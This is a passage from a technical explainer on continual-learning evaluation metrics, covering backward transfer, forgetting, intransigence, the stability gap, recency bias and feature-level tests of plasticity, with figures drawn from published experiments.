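The average final accuracy is 0.85 − (2/3) × 0.375 = 0.60 for System A and 0.667 − (2/3) × 0.10 = 0.60 for System B. System A's new-task accuracy is 0.183 higher, which exactly offsets its larger losses on old tasks. If the tasks are equal in size, this average is also the accuracy over all test images.

With the identity, a reader who knows two of the three numbers can work out the third and split a lead in final accuracy into its parts. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato published the full matrices from their experiments on CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks of five classes. The networks saw each training image once and were told which task each test image came from. A network with no protection against forgetting finished at 46.3% and iCaRL at 54.6%. The diagonals of their matrices average 58.6% and 62.9%. So a little over half of iCaRL's 8.3-point lead came from higher accuracy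 on new tasks, and the rest came from smaller losses afterwards, even though researchers usually present iCaRL as a remedy for forgetting. Twenty small separate networks, one per task, had zero backward transfer but finished at only 42.4%.

The backward transfer figures that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato printed beside these matrices (−12.3 and −8.3 points) are averages over all 20 tasks, although their formula averages over only the first 19. The figures can therefore be added directly to the diagonal average, without the factor 19/20.

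### Forgetting measured from the peak

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, objected that backward transfer looks only at the two ends of a task's history. Their forgetting measure starts from the best accuracy that the network ever had on the task before the last step:

F = (1/(T−1)) Σ_{j<T} (max_{j≤l<T} a_{l,j} − a_{T,j})

In their example, accuracy on task 1 is 0.7 after the first task, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Backward transfer gives a loss of 0.2, measured from the initial 0.7, while the forgetting measure gives a loss of 0.3, measured from the peak of 0.8. The peak is never lower than a_{j,j}, so F is always at least as large as the backward transfer loss. The two are equal when accuracy on every task peaks right after its own training, as in both invented systems. Accuracy usually peaks at that point in class-incremental learning, because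 each later task adds rival classes.

The measure shares the main weakness of backward transfer, since a network that learns nothing also forgets nothing. It is also absolute. A network that reached 90% on a task can lose 90 points, while one that only ever reached 40% can lose at most 40. Relative forgetting corrects for this by dividing each loss by the peak:

RF = (1/(T−1)) Σ_{j<T} (1 − a_{T,j} / max_{j≤l<T} a_{l,j})

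Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Stability-Plasticity Trade-off in Continual Learning from an Architectural Perspective*, report it alongside ordinary forgetting so as not to penalise networks that learn new tasks well. They trained networks of about 11 million weights with iCaRL on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, in ten tasks with 2,000 exemplars:

| Network | New-task accuracy | Forgetting | Relative forgetting |
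|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, the standard network, 18 layers | 86.4 | 35.8 | 41.1 |
| Wider version, 10 layers | 83.4 | 33.2 | 39.2 |
| Narrower version, 26 layers | 86.7 | 36.0 | 41.2 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that depth helps plasticity and width helps stability. The difference in new-task accuracy between the 18-layer and 10-layer networks is clear, at about three points with a standard deviation of less than one across five class orders. The difference in relative forgetting is only two points, with a standard deviation of about two. Assuming each task peaked straight after training, the identity gives final accuracies between 53.6% and 54.3% for all three networks, so final accuracy alone barely distinguishes them.

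None of these measures show whether a network has lost its knowledge of old classes or just can't readily use it. Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, tested this by letting networks adapt briefly to a handful of examples from an old task. Plain fine-tuning often scored close to chance on old tasks without the examples, but with five-shot adaptation it came close to methods that had replayed old images throughout training. The same number of examples helped much less on tasks the networks had never learned, so most of the recovery came from knowledge that had survived, which ordinary forgetting scores count as lost.

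### Why forward transfer is close to zero

Forward transfer is the third of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's metrics. It measures how well a network does on a task before training on it:

FWT = (1/(T−1)) Σ_{j≥2} (a_{j−1,j} − b_j)

Here b_j is the accuracy on task j of the network at random initialisation. The metric is higher when what a network learned in earlier tasks already works on the next one. This is possible when all tasks have the same labels. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method had a forward transfer of 0.66 on a version of MNIST where every task contains the same ten digits turned by a different angle, because a network that recognises digits at one angle also recognises them at a slightly larger one.

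On the CIFAR-100 split, where every task brings new classes, forward transfer was −0.0006 for the unprotected network and 0.0000 for both iCaRL and the separate networks. These values were near zero because each task had its own output layer, which held random weights until training on that task began, not because learning had failed. Even if the features had separated the five new classes perfectly, nothing would have linked each output to the right class. Accuracy on a task before training on it therefore stayed around 20%, which is chance for five classes and also the value of the baseline b_j.

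The result is even more predictable with a single head. If the head grows as classes arrive, it has no outputs for the new classes before training, so accuracy on them is exactly zero. If it has all its outputs from the start, earlier training has only lowered the unseen classes' logits, so the network almost never predicts them. On CIFAR-100 with 100 outputs, accuracy is then about 0% against a baseline of about 1%, however good the features are. Inamdar and colleagues likewise call the metric trivially zero when tasks share no outputs.

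A network needs at least a few labelled images to connect its features to new class names, so some researchers measure accuracy after a small amount of training. The learning curve area does this with Z_k, the average accuracy after k examples:

LCA_K = (1/(K+1)) Σ_{k=0..K} Z_k

Inamdar and colleagues point out that, despite its name, this metric is the average accuracy over the first K examples. A network that starts with high accuracy and barely improves can therefore score higher than one that starts low and improves quickly. They instead propose measuring the improvement with each added example.

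### Comparing with a reference model

A low diagonal entry can mean that the network learned poorly or that the task is hard. To separate the two, Chaudhry and colleagues compare the network with a joint reference, a model trained on all the data from tasks 1 to k at once. If a*_k is the reference's accuracy on task k, the intransigence on that task is

I_k = a*_k − a_{k,k}

Lower intransigence is better. Suppose the joint references for the invented systems reach 0.82 on task 2 and 0.78 on task 3. System B falls short by 0.32 and 0.18, so its mean intransigence is 0.25. System A exceeds the references by 0.03 and 0.02, so its mean is −0.025. The metric requires one extra joint training run for each task, although Chaudhry and colleagues allow an approximate reference where this takes too much computation.

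Chaudhry and colleagues interpret negative values as positive forward transfer, meaning that the earlier tasks helped the network learn the new one. In class-incremental learning, recency bias is often a likelier explanation. A network that assigns almost every input to the newest classes makes few mistakes on the newest test images because it rarely labels them as old classes. The joint reference lacks this bias, so it sometimes mistakes a new class for an old one.

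Results from Aguilar, Zainal and Kavehei (2026), in *Metaplasticity as adaptive gradient preconditioning for incremental learning*, on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks fit this explanation. Their percentages were:

| Training method | Final accuracy | Forgetting | Intransigence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, gradient descent with momentum | 8.8 | 72.0 | −5.9 |
| Fine-tuning, Adam optimiser | 7.6 | 72.6 | −5.2 |
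| Replay | 17.6 | 48.6 | 5.2 |
| Their method, which adds smaller updates for important weights to replay | 27.3 | 37.9 | 6.9 |

The two networks with the best scores for learning new tasks have final accuracies below 10%, the highest accuracy possible for a network that only predicts the last ten classes. Aguilar and colleagues interpret the negative scores as high plasticity.

The choice of reference probably matters too. For fine-tuning with momentum, the identity gives a new-task accuracy of about 8.8 + 0.9 × 72.0 = 73.6%. That is 5.9 points above the reference, which puts the reference at 67.7%, almost exactly the 67.8% that the jointly trained model reached on all 100 classes. So the reference appears to be one model that chose among 100 classes, while the incremental network chose among ten on its first task and 20 on its second. If so, part of the negative intransigence just reflects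 easier tests. Chaudhry and colleagues' definition avoids this by training a new reference on the same classes at each step.

Zheng and colleagues instead use a reference trained on one task alone and report a ratio:

Plasticity = (1/T) Σ_i a_{i,i} / a_ref,i

Zheng and colleagues pair a plasticity score with a stability score, which is one minus the relative forgetting. Both scores usually fall between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to compare datasets of different difficulty. On ImageNet-R in ten tasks, their method and a rival, SD-LoRA, started from the same pre-trained transformer and both finished at 72.9%. However, their method had a stability of 95.6% and a plasticity of 93.2%, compared with 91.8% and 95.6% for SD-LoRA. Zheng and colleagues conclude that papers should report stability and plasticity explicitly, since methods with similar average accuracy can differ substantially in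 both.

The single-task reference is also an imperfect comparison because, unlike the incremental network, it never has to tell new classes from old ones. A method that still recognizes old classes will sometimes label a new image as an old class, which lowers its plasticity score even if it learned the new classes just as well. A method that forgets the old classes avoids those mistakes. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, training with no protection against forgetting had the highest plasticity on three of the four datasets and the lowest stability on all four.

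Some papers merge the two sides again. Zhu and colleagues average forgetting F and intransigence I over the steps and report √(F² + I²), the distance from a perfect score of zero on both. Applied to the invented systems, this gives another ranking:

| Metric | System A | System B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final average accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 | neither |
| Average incremental accuracy | 0.742 | 0.717 | A |
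| New-task accuracy | 0.85 | 0.67 | A |
| Backward transfer | −0.375 | −0.10 | B |
| Relative forgetting | 0.43 | 0.12 | B |
| Mean intransigence | −0.025 | 0.25 | A |
| Combined forgetting and intransigence | 0.34 | 0.27 | B |

The combined score favours System B because squaring penalises one large weakness more than two moderate ones. Squaring also removes the minus sign, so a network that beats its reference by five points gets the same penalty as one that falls five points short. The better system for a given application depends on whether old or new classes matter more there.

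### With and without the task's identity

The accuracies in the matrix can be measured in two ways. In what Chaudhry and colleagues call multi-head evaluation, the network is told which task a test image comes from and chooses only among that task's classes, as in task-incremental learning. In single-head evaluation, it chooses among all the classes seen so far, as in class-incremental learning. Chaudhry and colleagues note that if a task had only one class, telling the network the task would give it the answer.

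The choice between multi-head and single-head evaluation changes what a column of the matrix means. With multi-head evaluation, a test on task 1 is equally hard at every step, so a fall in accuracy must come from changes in the network. Single-head tests get harder as classes arrive, as Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues warned, so even a network retrained from scratch on all the data at every step would show some "forgetting" by either standard formula.

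Multi-head evaluation, on the other hand, leaves out the mistakes that make class-incremental learning hard. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, report results in both forms on CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten classes that they split into five pairs:

| Method | Single-head accuracy (%) | Multi-head accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 19.6 | 61.0 |
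| Replay | 44.8 | 91.2 |
| ER-ACE, a refined form of replay | 65.2 | 93.2 |
| Joint training | 92.2 | 98.3 |

Guessing gives 10% in the single-head column and 50% in the multi-head column, so fine-tuning's multi-head score of 61.0% is only 11 points above chance. Replay trails joint training by about seven points when the pair is given and by 47 when it is not. So the replay networks could mostly tell the two classes of a pair apart, and most of their mistakes were confusing classes from different pairs. The two replay methods differ by only two points in the multi-head column but by 20 in the single-head column.

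Comparing published numbers therefore requires checking which evaluation each paper used. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's multi-head experiments gave a backward transfer of −0.12, while Aguilar and colleagues' single-head experiments gave forgetting of 72 points. Both results come from CIFAR-100 and networks with no protection against forgetting, but they measure different things.

### What happens between the ends of tasks

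Every metric so far uses accuracies measured after training on a task has finished. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, tested networks after every training update and found that accuracy on old tasks drops sharply within a few updates of starting a new task, then partly recovers before training on that task ends. They named this drop the stability gap.

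To measure it, they record the lowest accuracy that each old task reaches at any update n after its own training has ended, and average over the old tasks:

min-ACC = (1/(k−1)) Σ_{j<k} min_n a_{n,j}

Worst-case accuracy adds the current accuracy on the newest task, with the same weight that this task has in the ordinary average:

WC-ACC = (1/k) × (accuracy on task k now) + (1 − 1/k) × min-ACC

At the end of a task, WC-ACC is never higher than the ordinary average accuracy. The gap between them shows how much the network's accuracy varied during training.

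The main experiment trained a network with replay on Split MiniImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet split into 20 tasks of five classes. The network's final average accuracy was 32.9%. Its min-ACC was 0.5%, below the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes, so accuracy on each old task had, on average, fallen to almost zero at some point. WC-ACC was 4.1%, nearly all of it from the newest task. When the network was tested only every 1,000 updates, min-ACC was 3.6%, because most of the sharpest drops happened between tests.

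De Lange and colleagues explain the gap by splitting the gradient into a part for learning the new task and a part for retaining the old ones. At the end of a task, the network fits its stored old images well, so their gradient is close to zero, while new images produce large errors. The first updates on the next task therefore come almost entirely from the new images, and accuracy on the old classes falls. The errors on the stored images then grow and their gradient becomes larger, so replay preserves the old classes partly by relearning them.

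The same argument applies to methods that penalise change. Before the first update on a new task nothing has changed, so the penalties in elastic weight consolidation and learning without forgetting are zero just when the network needs protection. De Lange and colleagues found the gap in both methods and in Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, which alters any update that would increase the loss on stored images. The explanation fits this third method less well, because the method depends on the direction of the old gradients and not on their size. De Lange and colleagues leave its gap partly unexplained.

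Recency bias in a shared head cannot be the whole cause. The gap also appeared for the penalty methods on Split MNIST when every task had its own output layer, and in sequences where the classes never change. One such sequence had three tasks, each containing all ten digits, rotated by a fixed angle more than in the task before. Increasing that angle from 10 to 80 degrees lowered min-ACC by 25 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%, but lowered average accuracy at the end by only 6.6 points.

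If a network is trained offline and released only after each task, users never encounter the drop in accuracy, and the accuracies measured at the end of each task reflect the performance they get. If people use the network while it trains, its lowest accuracy may matter more than its average. De Lange and colleagues mention safety-critical uses and the risk that an attacker who controls the data could deliberately switch tasks to cause a temporary failure.

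Frequent testing also allows metrics that need no task boundaries. De Lange and colleagues define windowed forgetting as the largest fall in a task's accuracy within any window of w consecutive tests, averaged over tasks. Windowed plasticity is the same calculation for the largest rise. With a test after every update on Split MiniImageNet, windowed plasticity was 49.3 points for windows of ten tests and 67.6 for windows of 100, so most of the rise on a typical task happened within about ten updates. Windowed plasticity therefore reflects the speed of learning, which the diagonal of the matrix does not. But it counts any rise on any task, so it can be high for a network that learns nothing new if accuracy on an old task falls to zero and quickly recovers.

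## Does high accuracy on the newest classes show that a network can still learn?

Researchers usually measure the plasticity of a class-incremental network by its accuracy on the newest task. Inamdar and colleagues call this the standard measure, and *Feature Aggregation for Efficient Continual Learning of Complex Facial Expressions* (2025) uses intransigence, the gap to a jointly trained reference model, for the same purpose. But to classify an example of a new class correctly, the network must both tell the new classes apart and score the right one above every old class. How often it meets the second condition can change a great deal while its ability to learn stays the same.

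Some definitions of intransigence are even worse measures of plasticity. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026), which tests detectors for attacks on computer networks, computes intransigence as the joint model's accuracy on all classes minus the incremental model's. The invented Systems A and B both finished at 0.60, so they would have the same intransigence, although System A learned its new tasks far better. A neural network that learned every task perfectly and then forgot it would also count as intransigent.

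### How recency bias raises the score

Suppose we add a constant b to the logits of all the newest classes. The rankings within the new classes and within the old classes stay the same. If b is large and positive, the network always answers with a new class, so its new-task accuracy equals its accuracy when choosing among only the new classes. A large negative b reduces new-task accuracy to zero because the network never answers with a new class. A network that is right 80% of the time when choosing among the new classes can therefore have a new-task accuracy anywhere from 0% to 80%, depending on b, which doesn't affect its features.

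*What Must Replay Preserve?* (2026) uses this shift as a correction. It sets b so that the network's average predicted probability for the newest classes matches their known share of all classes, then compares final accuracy with and without the shift. Any accuracy the correction restores was lost to bias, because the shift cannot improve the network's choices among the newest classes or among the older ones.

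Training only on new images lowers the logits of the old classes, which works like adding a positive constant b to the logits of the new classes. *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* shows this effect in a method that penalises changes to important weights. When training also updated the head weights of classes absent from the current task, accuracy on each newest task was much higher, but it dropped sharply once the next task began.

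A network with this bias can also beat the joint reference. Aguilar and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning did so by about six points. Chaudhry and colleagues found that a network trained on 25 stored images of each old class beat its reference by 30 points on the tenth task of CIFAR-100, but its final accuracy over all tasks was 12.9%.

Good final accuracy does not rule out the bias either. Masana and colleagues found that the more accurate of the methods they examined for bias still favoured recent tasks. Hou and colleagues' method reached 47.3% accuracy with a gradual bias towards newer tasks, while iCaRL, which had removed most of the bias, reached 43.5%.

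### How protecting old classes lowers the score

The opposite error occurs when a method protects the old classes so strongly that the network rarely predicts the new ones. Chaudhry and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on MNIST, split into five pairs of digits. On the last pair, 8 and 9, its accuracy was 77 points below the reference when it had to choose among all ten digits, and one point below when it had to choose only between those two. The network could evidently learn to tell an 8 from a 9, but in the ten-digit test it mostly labelled both as older digits.

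Results with a few stored images support this reading. Path Integral, a similar method that also penalises changes to important weights, had an intransigence of 0.80 without stored images and 0.05 with ten images of each old digit. Pictures of old digits don't show what an 8 or a 9 looks like. They could only help the network tell new digits from old ones, so the missing 75 points of accuracy mostly reflected its failure to make that distinction.

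A low score can also result from both problems at once. In *PASS++*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 40 classes of CIFAR-100, froze its feature extractor and classified images from all 100 classes by their distance to each class's average feature vector. Accuracy on the 60 new classes was 31.0% when the network chose among all 100 classes and 40.6% when it chose among only the 60. Removing the old classes as possible answers therefore recovered only about ten points. The remaining errors were confusions among the new classes, which the features did not separate well enough.

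They then repeated the experiment, but in the first stage the network also had to learn rotated copies of each image as separate classes, which pushes it to learn more varied features. Accuracy among the 60 new classes rose to 52.1%. This improvement cannot come from a shift between the scores for old and new classes, so it is better evidence about the features than ordinary new-task accuracy would be.

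PASS++ is the name of their full method, which stores no images. It keeps one average feature vector per old class and adds noise to it to produce imitation features, which the head trains on alongside the new images. The researchers compared it with SSRE, another method without stored images, on CIFAR-100 with 50 classes in the first task and five in each of ten later ones:

| Method | Average incremental accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the last five classes (%) |
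|---|---|---|---|
| SSRE | 64.9 | 55.1 | 44.3 |
| PASS++ | 66.5 | 57.7 | 78.8 |

The 34-point difference on the newest classes has little effect on the averages, because five classes make up only a twentieth of the final test. If these figures come from the same runs, accuracy on the other 95 classes was 55.7% for SSRE and 56.6% for PASS++. Anyone who wanted a system that recognises new classes straight away would have strong reason to choose PASS++, but could not see this from either of the usual averages.

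Zhu, Zhang and colleagues interpret the result as better plasticity. That may be right, but SSRE's 44.3% could also come from a head that ranks new classes too low. PASS++ may benefit from some recency bias, since it was 22 points more accurate on the newest classes than on the rest. Testing each network on the five new classes alone, with only those classes to choose from, would show how much of the gap comes from features. The researchers also found that strengthening the two protections for old knowledge in PASS++ beyond a certain point lowered new-task accuracy, so the score partly depends on how strong the experimenter makes those protections.

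### Testing networks on tasks they have not met

Inamdar and colleagues tested plasticity more directly, by giving networks a handful of examples from future tasks. They trained on five sequences:

| Sequence | Content | Tasks | Classes per task | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEQ-MNIST-5 | pairs of digits | 5 | 2 | task-incremental |
| SEQ-CIFAR100-10 | random groups of classes | 10 | 10 | task-incremental |
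| SEQ-CIFAR100-20 | random groups of classes | 20 | 5 | task-incremental |
| STRUCT-CIFAR100-20 | groups of related classes | 20 | 5 | domain-incremental |
| ROT-MNIST-20 | the same ten digits, turned about 20° further each time | 20 | 10 | domain-incremental |

The network was a small fully connected one for the digit pairs and a ResNet-18 for everything else. The six training methods were:

- plain fine-tuning;
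- replay of stored images;
- DER++, which also replays the network's earlier outputs;
- elastic weight consolidation;
- A-GEM, which alters updates that would increase the loss on stored images;
- MER, which combines replay with meta-learning, meaning training that aims to make later learning easier.

They saved the network after each task and tested each saved copy on every past and future task, both without adaptation and after ten gradient steps on 1, 2, 5 or 10 examples of the task being tested.

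New-task accuracy was roughly the same for all methods on every sequence, but the methods differed clearly in how well they adapted to future tasks with ten examples. Elastic weight consolidation did well on the five digit pairs but poorly on longer sequences, and on the 20-task sequences its accuracy on future tasks fell after the first few tasks. Plain fine-tuning and the replay methods improved slightly over the same period on SEQ-CIFAR100-20. On ROT-MNIST-20, the last rotations return to the first ones, so the final tasks were easier for every method except elastic weight consolidation. A-GEM adapted well when tasks had little in common but badly when they overlapped.

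The ordinary score probably didn't show this because it comes after much more training than adaptation, which allows only ten updates. A task in SEQ-CIFAR100-20 has 2,500 training images, so 50 passes in batches of 32 give about 3,900 updates, enough for a network that learns slowly to catch up.

The researchers call the decline under elastic weight consolidation a loss of plasticity. They show that a network trained this way adapts worse than networks trained with other methods and worse than it did earlier in the sequence. The usual definition is stricter because it requires the network to adapt worse than a freshly initialised one, although *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) notes that researchers measure plasticity in different ways. A network trained with elastic weight consolidation might adapt worse than a fine-tuned one but still better than a fresh one, because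 some of its features are already useful.

Five examples largely restored accuracy on old tasks, and on some sequences just one or two examples per class improved it significantly. After ten examples, old-task accuracy stayed level over the 20-task sequences for every method except MER.

None of the five sequences is class-incremental. A network that knows the current task or adapts to it avoids most of the competition between old and new classes, which probably helps explain why new-task accuracy was so uniform. In class-incremental tests, new-task accuracy varies widely between methods, as with SSRE and PASS++, but much of that variation can come from the competition. The experiment therefore shows that new-task accuracy can hide differences in learning even without recency bias, but it doesn't show how large the differences between these six methods would be in a class-incremental benchmark.

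### Measuring the speed of adaptation

Inamdar and colleagues also wanted a number for how quickly a network improves as it receives more examples, which the learning curve area does not provide. Their measure, per-shot plasticity, uses the error curve and removes its starting and finishing levels. If Ē is the average height of the error curve between 0 and K examples, and e_max and e_min are the highest and lowest errors on it, then

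S = (Ē − e_min) / (e_max − e_min)

Lower is better. A network that reaches its best error after one example scores close to zero, and one that improves by the same amount with every example scores 0.5. Three invented networks show how the two measures differ:

| Network | Accuracy after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 examples (%) | Learning curve area (higher is better) | Per-shot plasticity (lower is better) |
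|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20, 50, 56, 59, 60 | 49.0 | 0.22 |
| Steady | 52, 54, 56, 58, 60 | 56.0 | 0.50 |
| Stuck | 50, 51, 51, 51, 51 | 50.8 | 0.13 |

The learning curve area ranks the steady network above the fast one, although the fast network gained 40 points from four examples and the steady one gained only eight points. Per-shot plasticity corrects this, but it gives the best score of all to the stuck network, which gained one point and then stopped. The metric's scaling removes the size of the improvement, so it measures only how early the improvement comes.

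This probably explains a conflict in the results. On SEQ-CIFAR100-20, elastic weight consolidation had some of the best per-shot plasticity on future tasks, even though its accuracy after ten examples was declining. A network that improves a little and then stops would produce both results. Replay methods, in contrast, had high accuracy after a few examples but improved more slowly than plain fine-tuning. Per-shot plasticity is therefore useful only when considered together with the accuracy gained.

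With the existing methods, the measure barely changed over the long sequences, so the networks did not learn faster with experience. Inamdar and colleagues did make networks learn faster over the 20-task CIFAR-100 sequences by adding a short round of meta-learning on a few examples from the next three tasks before each task began. A class-incremental benchmark would not allow this because the meta-learning uses data from future tasks.

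### Three readings of the same network

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, tested whether conclusions about plasticity depend on which part of the network one examines. Unlike Inamdar and colleagues, they ran their main experiments in the class-incremental setting. Their pre-trained language models learned to classify sentences by topic, by what a user wants or by the relation between two named things, in sequences of 5 to 15 tasks.

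They measured backward transfer and a second quantity, which they call forward transfer but which differs from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's metric of that name:

gain = (1/(T−1)) Σ_{i≥2} (a_{i,i} − a_{i−1,i})

This is how much the score on a task rises when the network trains on it. In the ordinary reading, a_{i−1,i} is close to zero, so the gain is nearly the same as new-task accuracy. Kim and colleagues computed both metrics in three ways:

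| Reading | What produces the score | Gain on a new task | Correlation of backward transfer with gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained head | the network's own answers | sometimes above 80 points | −0.13 on average, with mixed signs |
| Probe | a new linear classifier, trained on the frozen features | below 5 points on average | −0.19 on average, with mixed signs |
| Backbone | how well the features group by class, without a classifier | in between | −0.74 on average, negative in all 150 configurations |

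To evaluate the backbone, the researchers clustered its feature vectors, matched the clusters to classes and scored the match. Other measures that don't use clustering gave the same pattern.

The conclusions depend on the measurement. Measured through the trained head, networks appear to learn each task very well and then forget it almost completely. The probe shows little forgetting but also little learning, because the features usually already worked well for the new classes before the network trained on them. Only the backbone measurement shows a consistent trade-off, in which networks that keep more of their old structure gain less from new tasks.

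Part of the trade-off is arithmetic, because a higher accuracy straight after training, a_{i,i}, raises the gain and lowers backward transfer. Some negative correlation is therefore likely in any reading. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the contrast with the other two readings, which also include a_{i,i}.

Measured with the trained head, three methods each lost more than 82 points on old tasks in Banking77, a dataset of customers' questions to a bank. Their backbone gains were 2.7 points for LoRA (which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen), 6.1 for full fine-tuning and 16.9 for CLSER, a replay method. The features therefore changed much more under some methods than others, and the head's forgetting scores did not reflect this difference.

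A second experiment tested how much of the output layer's apparent gain was learning. The researchers froze the rest of the network and retrained only that layer on each task's training data, both before and after the network had learned the task, and then measured accuracy. On the two relation datasets, the gain fell by 30 to 40 points on average for every method. For a small Pythia model on TACRED, it fell from 94.4 to 4.9. In that case the features supported the new classes almost as well before the network learned the task as after, and nearly all of the original gain came from matching those features to the right labels.

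On the datasets of topics and user requests, by contrast, the gain hardly fell for three of the four methods. High accuracy on new classes therefore reflected new features in some sequences and only new labels in others, although the standard score is equally high in both cases.

Recency bias alone does not explain the disagreement between readings. When Kim and colleagues gave four encoder models the task identity, the trained head showed almost no forgetting and gains above 80 points for every method, but the backbone still showed the strongest trade-off.

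These measures can understate a network's plasticity. A pre-trained model whose features already separate the new classes has little room to improve, so its gain would be small however well it could learn. A gain near zero therefore suggests poor plasticity only if the task required new features. Image benchmarks that start from large pre-trained networks have the same problem.

### What network shape does to the score

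Researchers also use new-task accuracy to compare network designs. Lu and colleagues based their conclusion about depth and width largely on a wider, shallower network that scored lower on new tasks than the standard ResNet-18 but forgot less.

A weaker recency bias would also be expected to lower accuracy on new classes and reduce forgetting. Lu and colleagues tested a variant that kept the 18 layers and the width of ResNet-18 but changed the last pooling step so that the head received a feature vector four times as long. New-task accuracy fell from 86.4% to 84.6% and forgetting fell from 35.8 to 34.2 points, which fits this explanation. Nearly all of the feature extractor's design was unchanged, so the head may account for part of the effect they attribute to plasticity.

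Depth usually makes a network more accurate even with ordinary training, and new-task accuracy averages over all ten tasks, including the first. An architecture that was worse from the start would therefore have a lower average even if it had lost no ability to learn. To distinguish a weaker architecture from a loss of learning ability, one would need to train a fresh copy of each architecture on the same tasks.

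Lu and colleagues built a method on their finding. A deep, narrow network learns each new task, and a wide, shallow network, which preserves performance on the old classes, is also trained to match the first network's outputs. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, averaged over five training methods, the pair had an average incremental accuracy of 72.9%, compared with 70.3% for the wide network alone. Two wide networks reached 72.3%, so most of the benefit came from having a second network dedicated to new data, and only 0.6 points came from making it deep and narrow.

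### What new-task accuracy is still good for

New-task accuracy is a good practical measure of how often a system will recognise newly added classes right after an update. It rightly includes the effect of recency bias, because users also get the biased predictions. It needs to be reported with accuracy on the old classes, because a system that always predicts a new class can score highly while misclassifying every input from the old ones.

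Accuracy on the newest classes can reveal severe failures to learn. If a network scores poorly even when it chooses only among the new classes, after full training on a task that a fresh network can learn, then its learning is impaired. A high score rules out a failure that severe, but not a more gradual decline, which long training can hide.

The trend in accuracy on the newest classes may be more informative than the average over a sequence. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) records accuracy on each batch during training and treats a downward trend across equally difficult tasks as a sign of lost plasticity. On a class-incremental benchmark, this accuracy would have to be measured with the network choosing only among the new classes. Otherwise the trend would mix lost plasticity with the effect of the growing number of old classes that compete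 for each answer.

*Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) instead compares a network's accuracy on each task with its best accuracy on any task in the sequence, including later ones. This needs no second network, but a single easy task can set a standard that the network could never reach on the others.

Comparing a system with a version of itself that lacks its earlier experience helps separate learning from the difficulty of the task. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) does this for agents built on language models. Because a strong system can score highly without learning anything during the test, the benchmark runs each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every problem, and subtracts the second score from the first. Whatever makes a problem easy or hard for that system affects both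 runs. For an image classifier, the equivalent is to train a freshly initialised copy on the newest task, with the same data and number of updates, and compare how well the two networks tell the new classes apart.

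## Do networks with good scores go on improving their features?

As the experiments on language models showed, a network can reach high accuracy on new classes by learning new features or only by fitting new weights in the classifier head. A network that only fits new head weights relies on features it learned earlier, so it will do badly once a class requires features it lacks. Some researchers have therefore tested feature extractors separately from the heads trained with them.

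### Retraining the head on all the classes

Kim and Han tested this in 2023 for eight methods on ImageNet-1K. In their main experiment, a ResNet-18 learned 500 classes in its first task and 100 more in each of five later tasks, with 20 exemplars per old class. They froze the feature extractor after every task and trained a new head on it with the full ImageNet-1K training set. This breaks the rules of the benchmark, but it removes recency bias and any other fault of the original head, so the accuracy mostly reflects the features. They did the same with a jointly trained reference model, which they call the oracle.

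LUCIR in the table is Hou and colleagues' method, and SSIL is Ahn and colleagues'. POD penalises changes to the network's intermediate outputs, AFC protects the channels that matter most for old classes, and AANet combines a stable branch with one that learns more freely. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Retrained head, after first task | Retrained head, after last task | Change | Own head, final accuracy | Own head, average incremental accuracy |
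|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with exemplars | 60.4 | 52.2 | −8.2 | 31.5 | 41.4 |
| iCaRL | 61.8 | 53.9 | −7.9 | 17.2 | 31.5 |
| LUCIR | 62.1 | 62.8 | 0.7 | 41.0 | 55.6 |
| SSIL | 62.5 | 63.5 | 1.0 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| POD | 62.9 | 62.6 | −0.3 | 58.6 | 66.3 |
| AANet | 62.5 | 62.8 | 0.3 | 43.3 | 57.1 |
| AFC | 62.9 | 62.9 | 0.0 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| DER | 60.0 | 66.9 | 6.9 | 63.8 | 69.1 |
| Joint reference | 60.4 | 70.8 | 10.4 | 70.8 | 72.8 |

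The extra 500 classes improved the joint reference's features by 10.4 points. Five of the methods, LUCIR to AFC in the table, gained at most one point. Fine-tuning and iCaRL lost about eight points despite the exemplars. Only DER improved substantially. By the end, though, it passes six feature vectors to the head instead of one, and some of its gain may come from that extra size.

The differences between the methods' own scores mostly come from their heads. LUCIR finished at 41.0% and AFC at 59.0%, but with retrained heads they reached 62.8% and 62.9%. AFC's higher final accuracy therefore doesn't mean that it learned far more about the new classes.

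Kim and Han also measured accuracy on each group of classes separately. With fine-tuning, accuracy on a group peaked when the network had just trained on it and then fell, even though the head had been retrained on every class. LUCIR and AANet showed a smaller version of this pattern, so they learned some new features but soon lost them. The joint reference's accuracy on the first 500 classes rose as it trained on more classes. A network with static features therefore also lacks these gains on its old classes.

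### Measuring whether the features changed

A network could replace its features with different ones that work equally well, leaving its accuracy unchanged. To check whether this had happened, Kim and Han used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same images.

Suppose we pass b images through both networks and collect the outputs of one layer in the matrices X and Y, with one row per image. The product K = XXᵀ is a b × b table that contains the similarity of every pair of images in the first network, and L = YYᵀ is the same table for the second. After centring both tables, which makes every row and column average zero, we multiply them entry by entry and add up the results:

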